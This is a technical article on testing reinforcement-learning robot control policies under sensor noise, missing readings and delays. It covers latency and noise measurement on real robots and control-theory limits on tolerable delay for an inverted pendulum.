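# Testing control policies with sensor noise, missing readings and delayed actions

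## What these tests do and why simulators hide the problem

A control policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Legged-robot researchers mostly train such policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good behaviour. They mostly do this in a physics simulator, where practice is inexpensive and a fall breaks nothing. Unlike any real robot, the simulator also gives the policy the exact position and speed of the body parts at the moment of decision, and its motors respond instantly.

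In a stress test, an engineer adds random error to the readings, blanks some of them out, or delays readings and commands by a few hundredths of a second, then measures how much of its score the policy keeps. Some policies lose very little, while others fail immediately and the engineer has to work out why.

### Sense, compute, act

A walking robot reads its sensors, chooses an action and drives its motors many times a second. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) taught the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with typical hardware, to trot and gallop. Encoders measure the angles of its eight motors, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures the tilt and rotation of its body. A microcontroller collects the readings and sends them over a serial link to a small computer. The computer runs the neural network and sends commands back to the microcontroller, which drives the motors. The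 time between two decisions is called the control step. It is 20 ms for a policy that runs at 50 Hz, and 5 to 7 ms on the Minitaur.

The robot keeps moving during the delay. A shin that swings at 5 radians per second turns 0.1 radian, nearly 6 degrees, in 20 ms, so a torque computed from a 20 ms old angle is meant for a position the leg has already left. A late correction can push the body in the direction it is already moving. The robot then overshoots, corrects the overshoot late as well, and begins to rock. Delay is especially risky for upright robots, because they fall faster the farther they lean.

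### What the score measures

The usual score is the return, the total reward a policy collects in one episode. In Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a standard simulated walking task, the policy receives 17 numbers (eight positions and nine velocities) and outputs six joint torques every 0.008 seconds. Each step earns 1 point for staying up plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or 8 seconds, or earlier if the torso sinks below 0.8 m or tilts by more than 1 radian. A single fault that makes the walker fall early therefore loses the reward for every remaining step, which can be most of the return, even if the gait was good until then.

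Those 17 numbers come straight from the simulator, and reinforcement learning theory makes a matching assumption by treating the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state, the policy picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of what happens next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the state should summarise everything needed for a good choice, so that the history adds nothing. A policy for such a task therefore doesn't need memory.

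On a robot the policy instead gets an observation, which may be incomplete or wrong, so the task is partially observable. The Minitaur, for instance, has no sensors for its body's position or the forces under its feet. Earlier readings then carry information that the latest one lacks, and a policy may need memory to use it. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) points out that many simulated benchmark tasks also leave out part of the simulator's internal state, though in practice the rest is enough to control the body.

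### Why simulated time has no latency

Many simulators are step-driven. The program gives the policy the current state and advances the physics by one control step only after the policy returns an action. Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that simulated time stands still during the computation unless someone models the delay, so the action takes effect in the same state that prompted it. A network would earn the same return whether it needed 50 ms or 50 microseconds per decision.

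Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, called this scheme turn-based, as in a board game. They defined an alternative in which the policy has exactly one step to choose its action while the world continues to change under the previous action. This is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with a constant one-step delay, provided that the state includes the command still waiting to take effect. The state of the body alone is not enough to predict what happens next, because the pending command will also affect it. A delay of several steps leaves several commands pending, which is why a policy may be given an action history, a list of its recent commands, as extra input.

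Ramstedt and Pal then trained Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, in real-time versions of standard benchmarks, where it earned lower returns than in the turn-based versions. The policy did receive the pending command here, so missing information cannot explain the drop. They blamed the algorithm, which had to learn from data how a command passes through the delay. Some of the loss may come from acting one step late, which no algorithm can avoid. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) start from the same complaint about turn-based simulators and train game-playing programs in a version of Pac-Man where the ghosts keep moving while the program plans.

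Besides leaving out computing time, Bullet, the physics engine that Tan and colleagues used, applies motor commands and reports sensor readings without delay. They observed that this makes a controller's region of stability, the range of conditions in which its corrections steady the body instead of shaking it, much larger in simulation than on hardware. A policy that reacts violently to every small error can therefore do very well in simulation, and nothing in the training discourages it from relying on conditions that are stable only there. On the robot, the same policy oscillates and falls.

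Their own experiment supports this. They trained one group of controllers in the plain simulator, another in the plain simulator with random pushes, and a third with pushes in a simulator that had a realistic motor model and the robot's measured latency. The three best controllers from each group all did well in simulation, but on the robot only those from the third group performed about as well as they had in training. Practice at recovering from pushes therefore did not make up for an unrealistic control loop. Tan and colleagues report that controllers failed on the robot if either the motor model or the latency was missing, so modelling latency was necessary, but because the third group had both, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from latency. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) still names actuator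 dynamics and communication latency as the predominant reasons why policies trained only in simulation fail to transfer.

MuJoCo, the physics engine underneath Walker2D, gained general support for actuator and sensor delays in version 3.5.0, in February 2026, but users still have to turn them on. *Observation History and Delay*, a manual page for the robot-learning toolkit mjlab, describes delay as an option that defaults to zero. The settings that Gymnasium lists for the walker include neither noise nor delay. The only randomness there is a shift of at most 0.005 in each starting position and velocity.

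### The faults

Seven kinds of fault recur in these tests. In the table, s(t) is the true value at control step t, a(t) is the command the policy issues at that step, and k is a number of steps.

| Fault | What happens at step t |
|---|---|
| Observation noise | The policy receives s(t) plus a fresh random error |
| Bias | The policy receives s(t) plus an offset that stays constant or drifts slowly |
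| Dropped reading | The policy receives a default value, such as zero |
| Stuck reading | The policy receives the last measured value again, for some number of steps |
| Observation delay | The policy receives s(t − k) |
| Action delay | The policy issues a(t), but the body executes a(t − k) |
| Jitter | The delay k changes from one step to the next |

Noise is the mildest of these problems, since a policy can average it out over a few steps. The motor speeds that the Minitaur could calculate from its encoders are noisy in this sense, and Tan and colleagues left them out of the policy's input. Averaging does not remove bias. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a dancing humanoid whose policy had trained with ordinary zero-mean noise and so relied on the robot's estimate of its own position. On hardware, that estimate drifted, and the robot followed it sideways and fell during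 a dance with long stretches on one leg. Training with simulated drift lowered the policy's simulated reward from 40.3 to 35.4 but made it better on the real robot, which suggests that ranking policies by their clean scores can be misleading.

A depth camera that returns no distance for part of the scene produces dropped readings. A foot switch jammed with grit that still registers contact while the foot is in the air produces a stuck reading. A stuck reading can be harder to detect than a dropped one because it was correct a moment earlier.

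Observation delay often differs from sensor to sensor. The company Menlo's robot reads its joints in turn over a shared data bus, so when the policy runs, some joint readings can be two steps old while others are fresh. The standard example of action delay is a vehicle with slow brakes, which rolls on for a while after the brake command before it slows. The Minitaur robot has jitter because its computer does not run a real-time operating system. Its control loop runs at anywhere from 150 to 200 Hz, and its latency also fluctuates.

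Delay behaves differently from noise, though the two are easy to confuse. A delayed reading is accurate while the robot stands still, but once a joint moves, the reading always lags behind the true position by roughly the joint's speed multiplied by the delay. The usual remedy for noise, a low-pass filter that smooths out rapid changes, can make delay worse because it adds its own lag, as Lee warns. Observation delay and action delay add up around the loop. The latency that Tan and colleagues measured on the Minitaur, from sending a command to seeing the resulting movement in the sensor data, is the sum of both.

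### Testing a finished policy and training a new one

An engineer can introduce any of these faults after training or at the start of it. In a fixed-policy test, the engineer switches the fault on after training is finished, runs some episodes and records the return, without training the policy further. In a retrained comparison, the engineer trains a new policy with the fault present from the start.

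*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) tests a fixed policy on a legged robot that uses depth cameras to help it walk. Deleting points from the depth data or replacing them with random ones, at higher rates than any used in training, did not lower the success rate. With the front upper camera off, the same policy still managed most terrains but struggled with high obstacles that it had to see to climb. These results are specific to this policy and what it needs.

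In the best-known delay curves, each point comes from a policy trained with that delay. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two leading algorithms on each of four simulated tasks, from a pole on a cart to a humanoid, with delays from 0 to 20 steps. Final returns fell as the delay grew, but the curves don't show how a single finished policy declines as delay increases. The same paper also disturbs finished policies, but only by changing the body or its surroundings, such as leg length or ground friction. In many of those cases the policy failed completely.

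Suppose a policy scores 5,000 in the clean simulator and 500 with 40 ms of delay. If a new policy trained with that delay scores 4,500, the task was still feasible and the old policy had specialised in instant feedback. If the new policy also scores only 500, the old policy's low score is much weaker evidence of such specialisation. Perhaps no controller could balance that body with that delay, which a stability calculation can sometimes determine in advance. The new policy may instead have failed because it had no memory of its recent commands or because the algorithm learned badly.

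### An early benchmark and the question it left open

Researchers have long known about these faults. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced 31 simulated tasks, including noisy and delayed variants of five basic tasks. These variants combined Gaussian observation noise of standard deviation 0.1 with an action delay of three control steps, which is 0.15 seconds for the two cart-pole tasks and a car in a valley, and 0.06 seconds for two kinds of double pendulum. The hopper, the walker and the humanoids had no such variants, so the familiar locomotion scores were measured without noise or delay. Gymnasium's current walker has the same seven body parts and six motors, and it still has no noise or delay by default.

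Scores on the clean and faulty variants are also easy to compare wrongly. In the cart-pole balancing task, clean episodes lasted up to 500 steps and faulty ones up to 100. The reward cannot exceed 10 per step, so the maximum returns were 5,000 and 1,000. The algorithm TRPO averaged 4,869.8 on the clean task and 606.2 with noise and delay, an apparent loss of 88%, but as a share of the maximum its return fell from 97% to 61%. The return of a closely related algorithm, TNPG, rose from 80% of the maximum to 92%. Even these percentages are rough, because Duan and colleagues averaged returns over all of training and used networks with memory only for the faulty variants. They also trained the policies on the faults, so the figures belong with the retrained comparisons and cannot show how noise and delay would have affected a policy already trained on the clean task.

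Whether a perturbation is small depends on the range of the variable it affects. The cart-pole episode ends when the pole tilts by 0.2 radian or the cart moves 2.4 units from the centre. Noise of 0.1 is therefore about 4% of the distance the cart can move from the centre, but half the angle the pole can tilt.

A perturbation that looks small can make a policy's high return collapse for several reasons. The policy may have relied on the simulator's exact state and never learned to balance robustly. The noise may be large for the one reading that matters, the delay may be too long for any controller of that body to handle, or the test itself may contain an error. The return looks equally bad in all of these cases, so the tester has to find the cause before drawing any conclusion about the policy.

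## Measuring the delays and noise of the real system

To choose a meaningful amount of delay, testers need measurements from the robot that will run the policy, or from one like it. Adding 40 ms is a harsh test for a robot that responds in 5 ms but a lenient one for a robot that takes 80 ms. For a simulated benchmark robot that nobody has built, such as Walker2D, the nearest substitute is measurements from real hardware of similar size and quality.

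### Where the time goes

Lee counts latency from when a sensor takes a measurement to when the resulting command takes effect. This includes sensing, state estimation (software that infers quantities such as body speed from several sensors), network inference, communication and the motor's response. *Aero-VPA* (2026), on flying drones by camera, also includes the time a finished command waits for the next tick of the loop that sends it. This wait can last a whole period and averages half a period, which is 10 ms at 50 Hz.

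The largest delay often comes from a part of the system other than the neural network. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2026), where a camera guides the robot, one pass through the loop takes 71 ms. The camera accounts for 62 ms of that and network inference for less than 2 ms. The same loop takes 2 ms in simulation, which has no camera exposure, robot communication or actuation. In *ExtremControl* (2026), a humanoid copies a human operator with a lag of 54 ms. Its joints take 46 ms of that to follow their targets, including an average wait of 10 ms for a 50 Hz policy.

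These two totals are not directly comparable. The first allows 1 ms for actuation, which can hardly include the movement itself, while the second covers the time until the robot has moved. Anyone who uses a published latency should check where the measurement starts and ends.

Filters in the state estimator add delay that a program timer doesn't measure, because their output arrives promptly but reflects the recent past. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, note that motor drives often smooth joint velocities with cutoff frequencies as low as 25 to 50 Hz. The simplest such filter delays slow movements by 1/(2πf), where f is the cutoff frequency, which is about 3 to 6 ms for these cutoffs.

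All of these times fluctuate, so it's worth logging thousands of cycles and keeping the whole distribution, because an average doesn't show the occasional very late command. One such command can make a walking robot fall. *Aero-VPA* bases its safety calculation on the longest total delay measured.

### Measuring the whole loop

Sending a command and timing how long the movement takes to show up in the robot's sensor readings captures the whole delay, including stages that nobody thought to time separately. Tan and colleagues did this on the Minitaur with a spike in the motor signal that lasted one time step, just enough to make the motor twitch. The delay was 3 ms at the microcontroller, which runs the simple position control of the motors, and typically 15 to 19 ms at the onboard computer, which runs the policy. A stress test of the policy needs the second figure, which is two to four control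 steps at the Minitaur's 150 to 200 Hz. Readings reach the computer only once per step, so one spike can time the twitch only to within 5 to 7 ms, and the test needs repeating.

A spike is hard to pick out when the position sensor is noisy. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, worked with the Mini Pupper 2, a $300 four-legged robot whose servo motors cost $8 each. They commanded sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz and recorded the position that the servo reported. Then they used cross-correlation, which slides one recording along the other to find the shift at which the two match best. If u is the command and y the reported position, the delay is the shift τ that maximises

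C(τ) = Σ u(t) · y(t + τ)

where the sum runs over all the recorded times t. Because every sample contributes, much of the noise averages out. The best shift was 76 ms at every frequency from 1 to 6 Hz. Using several frequencies also removes an ambiguity: a 6 Hz wave repeats every 167 ms, so by itself it can't distinguish a delay of 76 ms from one of 243 ms.

Both methods rely on the robot's own readings of its movement, so separating action delay from observation delay requires an independent measurement. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) used a camera to film a marker on the end of the robot's arm together with a time code on a screen, while the arm followed periodic commands. Commands took 15.3 ms to produce motion, and joint readings took 26.4 ms to come back. A simulation that applied all 42 ms to the commands would have the right total delay, but its policy would receive more recent readings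 than the policy on the real robot does.

### A late motor and a slow motor

A pure delay leaves a command intact and carries it out later. A motor with limited bandwidth starts to respond at once but can't keep up with rapid changes, so it follows slow commands well and makes fast ones smaller. Bjelonic and colleagues describe a joint that has both properties with the formula

H(s) = e^(−sT) · P / (I s² + (d + D) s + P)

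H(s) is the ratio of actual to commanded joint position at the frequency set by s. The factor e^(−sT) is a pure delay of length T. The rest of the formula describes the slow response of a joint with inertia I and damping d, under a motor controller that pulls the joint towards the target with stiffness P and adds damping D.

To find these values, they hung each robot in the air and swung its legs with commands of rising frequency. They replayed the commands in 4,096 parallel simulations with different parameters and searched for the set that best reproduced the recorded joint positions. About 20 seconds of data was enough. They estimated a pure delay of 7.5 ms for both ANYmal and Tytan, two quadrupeds of just over 50 kg. That is three samples of their 400 Hz recordings, so the true values may differ by a millisecond or so.

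Most of the lag in ANYmal's joints comes from their slow response rather than from pure delay. The fitted damping is about 5 N·m·s/rad, the inertia is roughly 0.08 kg·m², and the controller has P = 85 and D = 0.6. With these values, the formula gives a total lag of about 72 ms for a 1 Hz sine wave and 53 ms for a 6 Hz one. At 6 Hz, the leg completes only 40% of the commanded swing. A tester who tried only 1 Hz would find nearly the same lag as on the Mini Pupper, and might then simulate a pure delay almost ten times too long.

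The Mini Pupper's lag stayed at 76 ms as the frequency rose, as it would with a pure delay. But its servos are also slow, since their tracking got worse above 3 Hz.

A policy can speed up a slow motor's response by sending a larger command than the motion requires, up to the torque limit, but no command can recover the time lost to a pure delay. *ExtremControl* shortens the humanoid's lag in this way, by adding a command proportional to the target's speed. If a simulation models a slow motor as a pure delay, the policy can't use this correction, and rapidly changing commands pass through at full size when a real motor would weaken them.

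Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) point out in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that a motor's electrical circuit also smooths torque commands. How much that matters depends on the motor. On Tytan's hip, Bjelonic and colleagues found a bandwidth of about 346 Hz and a dead time of 0.4 ms, which would hardly affect a 50 Hz policy.

### Measuring noise

Bao and colleagues list errors in real robots that are more varied than the random noise in most simulations. They include rounding to the sensor's resolution, drifting bias, errors that resemble the previous error, irregular timing and occasional lost readings. Measuring only the standard deviation misses most of these.

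To start measuring sensor noise, the tester logs every channel for a minute with the robot standing still and its motors on, then computes the standard deviation of each channel. The result can be too low. For example, a coarse encoder may repeat the same number for the whole minute, giving a standard deviation of zero even though the joint is half an encoder step from the reported angle.

The bias is the difference between the average of the same log and a known value. A level surface provides the known value for tilt, and a mechanical stop can provide it for a joint. Bjelonic and colleagues included a constant offset for each joint in their fit, and it was as large as 0.028 radian (1.6 degrees) on one of Tytan's knees. A longer log also shows drift. Tan and colleagues left the Minitaur's heading out of the policy's input because the IMU's estimate of it drifted quickly.

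The correlation between sensor errors over time determines how much a policy gains by averaging readings. With independent errors, averaging n readings divides the noise by √n. If each error instead carries over 90% of the previous one, the policy needs about 19 times as many readings for the same noise reduction. Even so, *Proprioceptive Invariant State Estimation for Humanoid Robots on Non-Inertial Ground* (2026) treats sensor errors as independent and relies on calibration and tuning to compensate for correlation and drift.

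Correlation also affects velocity. The Mini Pupper's servos measure only position, so the robot has to calculate joint velocity as the difference between successive positions divided by the time Δt between them. If σ is the standard deviation of the position error and ρ the correlation between successive errors, then

velocity noise = σ · √(2(1 − ρ)) / Δt

Weddington and colleagues measured position noise of 0.101 radian and velocity noise of 3.17 rad/s at 25 Hz. If velocity is calculated from the difference between successive position readings, independent position errors would give velocity noise of 3.57 rad/s, so these figures imply a correlation of about 0.2 between successive errors. With the same correlation at 50 Hz, the velocity noise would double. A simulation that adds unrelated noise to position and velocity omits this link between them.

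Measuring sensor error on a moving robot requires an outside reference. *Noise Analysis and Hierarchical Adaptive Body State Estimator For Biped Robot Walking* (2025) used a depth camera and markers on a biped's links to capture the joint angles while the joints followed a planned trajectory. The camera's clock and the robot's clock must agree, because a delay between them otherwise looks like noise. At a joint speed of 5 rad/s, a 15 ms mismatch makes a perfect sensor appear to be off by 0.075 rad.

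A footfall can cause a brief, large error that hardly changes the standard deviation of the whole walk, so the tester can also report the 99th percentile of the error or look only at the moments around touchdown. *Contact-Anchored Proprioceptive Odometry for Legged and Wheel-Legged Robots* (2026) describes spikes in the foot speeds calculated from joint encoders. A filter removed the spikes but made the estimated body speed lag slightly.

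To measure lost readings, the tester numbers the messages and counts the gaps in the sequence. The length of the gaps matters as much as their number, since a policy may tolerate a hundred single losses but fail during one half-second outage. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026), which describes a remotely operated android, reports that the network tool ping detected no packet loss during any of the latency measurements. However, ping tests only the network, and short tests can miss rare events. If a robot loses none of 3,000 readings in one minute at 50 Hz, its true loss rate could still be as high as 0.1%.

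### Published noise ranges

A tester without a robot can use the noise ranges that other researchers add in training. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) chose the ranges in *LoComposition* for the Go2, a four-legged Unitree robot. The other ranges in the table are for humanoids and come from *CrossBFM* (2026), *Mind Your Steps* (2026), *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) and *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026). Gravity direction is a vector of length 1 that points straight down, measured relative to the robot's body, so it shows how far the body tilts. When the robot is nearly upright, an error of 0.05 in one component means about 3 degrees of tilt.

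| Source | Joint position (rad) | Joint velocity (rad/s) | Angular velocity of the body (rad/s) | Gravity direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kordos and colleagues | ±0.01 | ±0.2 | ±0.001 | ±0.05 |
| *CrossBFM* | ±0.01 | ±0.1 | ±0.1 | ±0.1 (on roll and pitch) |
| *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* | ±0.01 | ±1.0 | 0.1, Gaussian | ±0.05 |
| *Mind Your Steps* | 0.03, Gaussian | 0.3, Gaussian | 0.2, Gaussian | 0.015, Gaussian |
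| *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* | ±0.1 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | ±0.15 |

The sign ± marks uniform noise, in which every value within the limits is equally likely. Its standard deviation is only 58% of the limit, so ±0.1 is much milder than Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives the Gaussian noise on angular velocity as N(0, 0.1). The second number in this notation can be either the standard deviation or the variance. If 0.1 is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.32.

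The ranges for angular velocity differ by a factor of 500, which is hard to explain by sensor quality alone. These ranges are training settings and partly reflect how cautious the researchers were. They also don't cover every robot. The Mini Pupper's measured position noise is nearly twice the standard deviation of the widest position range in the table, and its measured velocity noise is more than five times that of the widest velocity range.

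The paper on visible-reachable workspace simulates bias by adding a constant joint offset of up to 0.05 radian in each episode, five times the limit of its random noise. *CrossBFM* and *CAP* (2026), a paper on humanoid parkour, limit this bias to 0.01 radian, less than the offset on Tytan's knee.

### From milliseconds to steps

Simulators usually apply delays in whole steps, so the tester divides the measured delay by the step length. The physics and the policy can run at different rates in the same simulation. Kordos and colleagues run the physics at 200 Hz (5 ms steps) and the policy at 50 Hz (20 ms steps), so a delay of 20 ms is four physics steps or one control step.

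A delay given only as a number of steps is therefore ambiguous. The actuator delay in *CrossBFM* ranges from 0 to 4 physics steps, which would be up to 20 ms with 5 ms steps but only 8 ms with 2 ms steps. *CAP* avoids the problem by giving its range both as 0 to 3 simulation substeps and as 0 to 15 ms. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) gives a range of 0 to 20 ms and states that the maximum equals one control cycle. For the Mini Pupper, Weddington and colleagues simulated delays of 33 to 43 physics steps at 500 Hz, which is 66 to 86 ms, centred on their measurement.

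Default control steps differ just as much between benchmarks. The next table lists them for some common tasks in Gymnasium and the DeepMind Control Suite, which also uses MuJoCo.

| Task | Gymnasium | DeepMind Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 40 ms | 10 ms |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Hopper | 8 ms | 20 ms |
| Walker | 8 ms | 25 ms |
| Cheetah | 50 ms | 10 ms |
| Four-legged body (Ant, Quadruped) | 50 ms | 20 ms |
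| Humanoid | 15 ms | 25 ms |

One step of delay lasts three times as long for the DeepMind walker as for the Gymnasium walker, but for the cheetah, the Gymnasium step is five times as long as the DeepMind one. Step lengths also differ within one collection. At the default step lengths, the 20-step delays of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues would last 200 ms for the pole on a cart and 500 ms for the walker. Some training code also repeats each action for two or more steps, which makes the effective step longer.

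Whole control steps can also be too coarse a unit for delay. The Minitaur's delay of 15 to 19 ms is about two control steps of the Gymnasium walker but well under half a step of the Gymnasium cheetah, whose steps last 50 ms. A realistic delay for the cheetah has to be counted in the shorter physics steps within each control step.

### Scaling noise to each channel

Noise has a similar problem with units. Suppose that during normal walking a joint's angle has a standard deviation of 0.3 rad and its velocity has a standard deviation of 4 rad/s. Noise of 0.1 on every channel would then be a third of the angle's normal variation but only 2.5% of the velocity's. If the policy failed, the tester might conclude that it depends more on angles than on velocities, when the test had just disturbed the angles more.

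In the Mini Pupper experiments, Weddington and colleagues added noise of the same size to all 36 channels of joint position, velocity and motor effort at once. Above about 0.2, the noise damaged the gait more than replacing all 36 readings with zero did. They compared the measured noise with this threshold and judged the position readings (0.101 radian of noise) marginally useful and the velocity readings (3.17 rad/s) harmful. But an error of 0.2 is large for a joint angle in radians and small for a joint velocity in rad/s, so noise in the position channels may have caused most of the damage. The velocity readings may well be harmful, but showing this would require varying the noise on those channels alone.

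To scale the noise to each channel, the tester first runs the policy without faults and computes the standard deviation sᵢ of each channel i. The tester then adds noise with a standard deviation of α · sᵢ to that channel, using the same α for all channels, such as 0.05 or 0.1. The standard deviation works better here than the full range, because a single fall can widen the range. Many policies, including those of Kordos and colleagues, rescale their inputs before passing them to the network, so the effect of noise of 0.05 depends on whether it is added before or after rescaling.

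Scaled noise is useful for comparing channels but is a poor guide to a particular robot, because a reading's spread doesn't show how accurately a sensor measures it. Torso height barely changes in a steady walk, so its scaled noise would be tiny, yet a robot without a direct height sensor may estimate it poorly. To predict how the policy will do on hardware, the tester should use each sensor's measured noise in its own units.

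## Working out what any controller could tolerate

A tester who knows the real system's delay and noise can estimate, before running an episode, whether any controller could pass a given test. For a body that tips over, a short calculation gives the longest delay its corrections can have and the least movement that sensor noise will cause. If a policy collapses well inside those limits, the cause is probably the policy or the test set-up, but a collapse in a test beyond them reveals little about the policy.

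Some machines are impossible for anyone to control. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) describes a supposedly safe motorcycle with rear-wheel steering, commissioned by the US Department of Transportation, that nobody could ride. Åström attributes this to the dynamics of rear-wheel steering, so more practice would hardly have helped.

### Crossover frequency, phase margin and delay margin

Suppose a balancing robot wobbles in a steady rhythm, and its controller responds with commands that move the body. The resulting movement is larger than the original wobble at some frequencies and smaller at others. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the two movements are the same size.

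At the crossover frequency, the effect of a correction depends on how late it comes. The phase margin is the extra lag the correction could have at that frequency before the wobble sustained itself. Engineers express it as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle.

A delay of τ seconds shifts a wave of frequency ω by ω · τ radians. The delay that uses up the whole phase margin is therefore

delay margin = phase margin (in radians) / crossover frequency (in radians per second)

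If a loop has several crossover frequencies, the smallest result counts. The delay can be anywhere in the loop.

*Delay and delay margin*, a page of online lecture notes, works through an example in which the controller's response becomes ten times stronger. The crossover frequency rises from 0.5 to 5 rad/s, and the phase margin falls only from about 100° to 85°, but the delay margin drops from 3.49 seconds to about 0.3. A system can therefore have a large phase margin and still tolerate little delay.

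### One pendulum and two controllers

An inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a rod, is the simplest model of a body that falls over. If the weight is one metre above the pivot and the tilt θ is small, its angular acceleration is

θ″ = 9.81 · θ − (kp · θ + kd · θ′)

The first term is gravity, which pulls the pendulum further over, and the bracket is the controller's correction. The gain kp sets how strongly the controller responds to the angle, and kd sets how strongly it responds to the angular velocity θ′. Without correction, a tilt grows at a rate of √9.81 = 3.13 per second and doubles about every 0.22 seconds. A neural network has no fixed gains, but near a given posture its local slopes (how much the command changes when a reading changes slightly) have the same effect.

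To find the crossover frequency, imagine a wobble of frequency ω. A command of size 1 moves the pendulum by 1/(ω² + 9.81), and the controller answers a tilt of size 1 with a command of size √(kp² + kd²ω²). The wobble comes back at its original size when

√(kp² + kd²ω²) = ω² + 9.81

The velocity of a wobble is a quarter of a cycle ahead of its angle, so the velocity term makes the correction earlier. The whole phase margin here comes from that term and equals arctan(kd · ω / kp).

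With kp = 20 and kd = 6, the crossover frequency is 5.24 rad/s and the phase margin is arctan(1.57), or 1.00 radian. Dividing the phase margin by the crossover frequency gives a delay margin of 0.19 seconds. With kp = 400 and kd = 40, the crossover frequency is 40.9 rad/s, the phase margin is arctan(4.09), or 1.33 radians, and the delay margin is 0.033 seconds.

| | kp = 20, kd = 6 | kp = 400, kd = 40 |
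|---|---|---|
| Time for a tilt to shrink to a tenth | 1.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Crossover frequency | 5.24 rad/s (0.8 Hz) | 40.9 rad/s (6.5 Hz) |
| Phase margin | 57.5° | 76.3° |
| Delay margin | 192 ms | 33 ms |
| Delay margin left at 50 Hz | 182 ms | 23 ms |
| Noise in the command | 1.2 rad/s² | 8.9 rad/s² |

In a simulator without noise or delay, the high-gain controller looks better. It recovers between five and six times faster and even has a larger phase margin. But with 40 ms of delay, it fails in a growing oscillation of roughly 6 Hz, while the low-gain controller could tolerate about another 150 ms. This pendulum can clearly be balanced with a 40 ms delay, so the high-gain controller fails because of its gains.

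The row for 50 Hz accounts for a digital controller holding each command constant for 20 ms. The command is on average 10 ms old while it acts, which uses up about 10 ms of the margin before the tester adds any delay. The low-gain controller can then tolerate nine whole control steps of added delay, and the high-gain controller only one. With that one step, the high-gain pendulum rings at about 7 Hz after a push, and the ringing takes nearly 0.4 seconds to halve. A second step makes the pendulum fall, so a benchmark score that collapses between one and two steps of delay is consistent with high gains.

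The last row assumes errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 rad in the angle and 0.2 rad/s in the velocity. These are the numbers that Kordos and colleagues used as limits for joint noise in training. If the two errors are independent, the noise in the command is

√((kp · 0.01)² + (kd · 0.2)²)

This gives √(0.04 + 1.44) = 1.2 rad/s² for the low gains and √(16 + 64) = 8.9 rad/s² for the high ones. The second is almost as large as the 9.81 rad/s² that gravity would give the same pendulum if it were horizontal. The pendulum's inertia smooths out much of this noise, but a real motor would have to produce all of it. In both cases the velocity reading contributes more noise than the angle reading.

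### The longest delay

Lowering the gains increases the delay margin only up to a point. If kp is below 9.81, gravity is stronger than the correction and the pendulum falls even without delay. According to *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021), this type of feedback can tolerate a delay of at most √(2l/g), even with the best possible gains, where l is the pendulum's length and g is gravity. For a length of one metre, that is 0.45 seconds.

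*The time-delayed inverted pendulum* (Milton, Cabrera and colleagues, 2009) explains that as the delay grows, the set of gains that keep the pendulum upright shrinks, until none are left at the critical delay. A controller close to this limit therefore has almost no room for other errors, such as a slightly weak motor. The critical delay increases with the pendulum's length, which fits the everyday experience that a long stick is easier to balance on a fingertip than a short one.

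A controller with memory can do better than one that only multiplies the latest angle and velocity by fixed gains. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, settled how much better for linear time-invariant controllers, whose response is proportional to their input and follows the same rule at all times. They proved that the achievable delay margin is finite whenever the uncontrolled system has an unstable mode other than a simple drift. As *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) restates the formula, a system that tips over at rate p has a limit of

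delay margin ≤ 2/p

For the pendulum, this limit is 0.64 seconds. Some controllers can come as close to the limit as desired if the system has only one unstable mode and no further obstacle like the one that made the motorcycle unridable. But in the example Middleton and Miller calculated, very small errors in the strength of the motor's response made such controllers unstable. Middleton and Miller do not recommend them for practical use.

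Åström's rule of thumb leaves a margin for such errors. It keeps p · τ, the growth rate multiplied by the delay, below 0.33. For the one-metre pendulum, this allows a delay of up to about 105 ms.

| Delay in the loop | What happens to the one-metre pendulum |
|---|---|
| 33 ms | The high-gain controller becomes unstable |
| 105 ms | The delay reaches Åström's rule of thumb |
| 192 ms | The low-gain controller becomes unstable |
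| 452 ms | No choice of kp and kd works any longer |
| 639 ms | No linear time-invariant controller can work at every delay from zero up to this one |

Middleton and Miller's limit, in the last row, applies to a single controller that has to work without delay and also with every delay up to the limit. A fixed-policy test is similar because the policy was trained without the delay. The limit does not apply to a controller designed for one known delay, which can use a model of the body and its own recent commands to predict where the body is now. *Compensation of Input/Output Delays for Retarded Systems by Sequential Predictors* (2026) presents a chain of such predictors for a pendulum with delays in its measurements, its commands and its damping. A delay above 2/p therefore does not prove that a comparison policy retrained with that delay must fail. Middleton and Miller also cite earlier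 proofs that linear controllers whose rule varies over time can have delay margins as large as desired.

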